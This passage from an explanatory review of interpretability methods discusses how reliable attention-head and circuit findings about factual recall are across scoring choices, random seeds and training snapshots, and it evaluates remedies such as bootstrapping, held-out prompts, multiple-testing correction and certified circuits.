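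The level of detail at which a circuit is scored can change the score more than any of these factors. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored their copying circuits in two ways. The strict version kept only the selected connections, while the lenient version kept a component's entire output to later layers if the circuit included any of its connections. The lenient version raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so it could make a poor circuit look almost perfect.

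They also repeated the transfer test with other replacement values. When they replaced the removed signals with values from another prompt, connections found in one band helped slightly more on that band than on others. With zeros or averages, this advantage disappeared or was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the advantage came from the ablation method, but zero ablation left the larger models near chance, where a small difference would be hard to see.

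### Attention heads in retrained models

Every result about L22H17 comes from one trained copy of Pythia-2.8b. Training starts from random weights, so a second copy with the same design and data might divide the work among its heads differently. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small GPT-like models repeatedly with different random seeds. They trained each 2-, 4- or 8-layer design 50 times and each 12-layer design, which matches GPT-2 small, five times.

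Head 3 in one copy may correspond to head 7 in another, so the researchers compared attention patterns rather than head numbers. For each head $h$, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. They then averaged these best matches over the other $N-1$ copies:

$$\text{stability}(h) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{h'} \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p} \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A^{(n)}_{h'}(p)\big)$$

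$A_h(p)$ is the head's full attention pattern on prompt $p$, written as one long vector, and $P$ is the number of prompts, here 100. A value of 1 means every copy has a head with the same pattern.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through the model. Most of the mixed heads in the knockout experiment on Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, are at a similar relative depth, but nobody has shown that the stability pattern holds in a model with that many layers.

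The measure has some weaknesses for studying recall. It compares where heads attend, not what they copy, so two heads could match perfectly while one extracts sports and the other countries. Attention sinks can also inflate the score by making the patterns of many heads look alike. So can the first token, which can attend only to itself in every head. The first token's effect is largest in short prompts, which may partly explain why stability fell sharply as the researchers lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens.

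Bali and colleagues also ablated each head and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within each layer, they correlated this decline with the head's stability. The correlations tended to become more negative in later layers, which suggests that unstable heads there matter more than stable heads in the same layer. If this is right, the heads that researchers most want to explain may be the hardest to find again in a retrained model.

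But the researchers describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. In a layer with only eight heads, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Self-repair could also hide the importance of some heads. The finding is a reason to test the later recall heads in retrained models, but it isn't strong evidence that those heads are unstable.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, although the researchers used a different similarity measure for it, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The result makes sense because two copies can reach a similar total in the stream with different contributions from individual heads. A claim that heads move information about the landmark to the final token may therefore hold in every copy, even those with no head that corresponds closely to L22H17.

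Training with AdamW, a common algorithm that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well those models predicted text. Bali and colleagues mention an existing set of Pythia models trained with nine seeds, which researchers could use to test whether subject, relation and mixed heads appear in similar proportions across seeds.

### Recall heads over the course of training

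The heads that contribute to recall also change as a single model trains. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied 40 training snapshots and the final version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads. They used 160 facts covering ten relations, including athletes' sports and countries' capitals.

For each predicted token, they traced contributions backwards from the output and kept those above a threshold. They sorted the heads by how widely each head contributed. General heads contribute throughout the sentence, relation-answer heads to the answers for a particular relation, and fact-specific heads to the answer for a particular fact. A separate group of entity heads stayed small.

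The number of active heads grew from 113 in the first snapshot to 423 in the final model. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and fact-specific heads from 11 to 99. From one snapshot to the next, a general head remained general 95% of the time, while a fact-specific head kept its role only 48% of the time. It became inactive 29% of the time and became a relation-answer head 21% of the time.

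Much of this change happened after the model had learned the facts. It reached 80% accuracy on places and sports after about 104 billion tokens of training, and on people's names after about 293 billion. In the last snapshot, at 838 billion tokens, the overlap with the final model's fact-specific heads was still only about 0.2. But that snapshot comes less than a third of the way through training, so the low overlap doesn't show that these heads were still changing near the end.

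Some of the apparent turnover is probably noise. Hakimi and colleagues label a head general based on an average over all 160 facts and nearly every token, but they can label a head fact-specific because of a single answer. A small change that moves one contribution across the threshold can therefore change a fact-specific label, but it will hardly affect a general one. General heads would look more stable even if both kinds changed at the same rate.

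In OLMo-7B, heads in the early and late layers changed roles most often, while layers 10–18 were comparatively stable. But Bali and colleagues found that the middle layers were the least stable across retrained models. These results are compatible because random differences early in training could give middle-layer heads different roles in each copy, and those roles could then persist. One study also compared attention patterns, while the other compared contributions to predictions.

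### What the remedies can fix

Researchers have proposed several ways to make such findings more reliable, but none of the studies below tested its remedy on factual recall.

The bootstrap is the easiest method to apply. Researchers can resample their prompts many times, recalculate a head's average effect each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples and, tentatively, an average overlap between circuits above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight rows in their results meets this standard, the one for verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

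A bootstrap can't show how a head behaves on kinds of prompts missing from the dataset. If every athlete in the dataset plays basketball, every resample will contain only basketball players, and L22H17 will look reliably important for sports in general. The bootstrap is also crude with very few prompts. A resample of six leaves out any given prompt about a third of the time, so an effect that comes mainly from the Colosseum prompt, as in the eighteen rank changes, would shrink sharply in those resamples.

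Held-out prompts test whether a result carries over to examples that were not used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 1,050 prompts per condition to find circuits, 225 to choose settings and 225 for the final test. For factual recall, researchers should hold out whole subjects, because a model may process "The Colosseum is in the city of" much like "The Colosseum is in the country of". Holding out a whole sport would be a harder test, and would show that L22H17 is a basketball head.

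Testing many heads produces false positives, just as trying several statistical tests does. Among 1,024 heads with no effect, about 51 would still be significant at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Bayat Makou and colleagues applied to their comparisons, limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

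$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and reports the first $k$ results.

For the procedure to report ten of the 1,024 heads, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most about 0.0005. A sign test on six prompts can't produce a p-value below 0.031, even if all six change in the same direction, so no head could pass unless at least 640 heads had p-values that low. With twelve prompts, ten heads that always changed in the same direction would be enough. The procedure therefore shows how a small sample limits which heads can be detected, but it doesn't distinguish a head that matters on every prompt from one that matters only on basketball prompts.

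Hypothesis tests can also assess a finished circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define three requirements for an ideal circuit. The circuit should perform as well as the full model, the model should be unable to do the task without it, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. The researchers tested six published circuits, two built by hand and four discovered in trained transformers. Of the four discovered circuits, the one for continuing a repeated pattern passed two of the three tests, and the one for completing code documentation passed the test for having no unnecessary connections.

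Redundancy makes these requirements hard to meet together. If heads A and B can replace each other, a circuit with only A fails the second requirement, because the model can still use B after A is removed. A circuit with both heads fails the third, because the model needs only one of them. A circuit can therefore fail a test because the model has backup heads rather than because the researchers found the wrong ones.

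Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their method deletes each prompt with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if the share of searches that select it is reliably above a threshold $\tau$. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to keep a component will then stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ prompts, where

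$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With a threshold of 95%, deleting 60% of the prompts in each search gives $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a change to any one prompt. Covering five changes requires deleting about 89%.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, using the tasks with names and years. On held-out prompts, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38–75% fewer connections. On an altered version of a harder names task, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because they tuned the deletion rate and threshold for each task and reported the best setting.

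The guarantee covers only the stability of the search, so a certified result can still be wrong. A dataset of basketball players could lead to L22H17 being certified as a head for sports, and any mistake the search makes every time would also be certified. The certified circuit could also omit redundant heads. If half of the searches select head A and the other half select head B, neither reaches the threshold, and the circuit contains neither, even though the model needs one of them. The high accuracy of the certified circuits suggests that this had little effect in GPT-2 small.

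Certification also needs far more prompts than most recall experiments use. Chughtai and colleagues had seven landmarks for "is in the country of", so deleting 60% would leave about three for each search. Covering five changes would require deleting 89%, which would leave most searches with one landmark or none.
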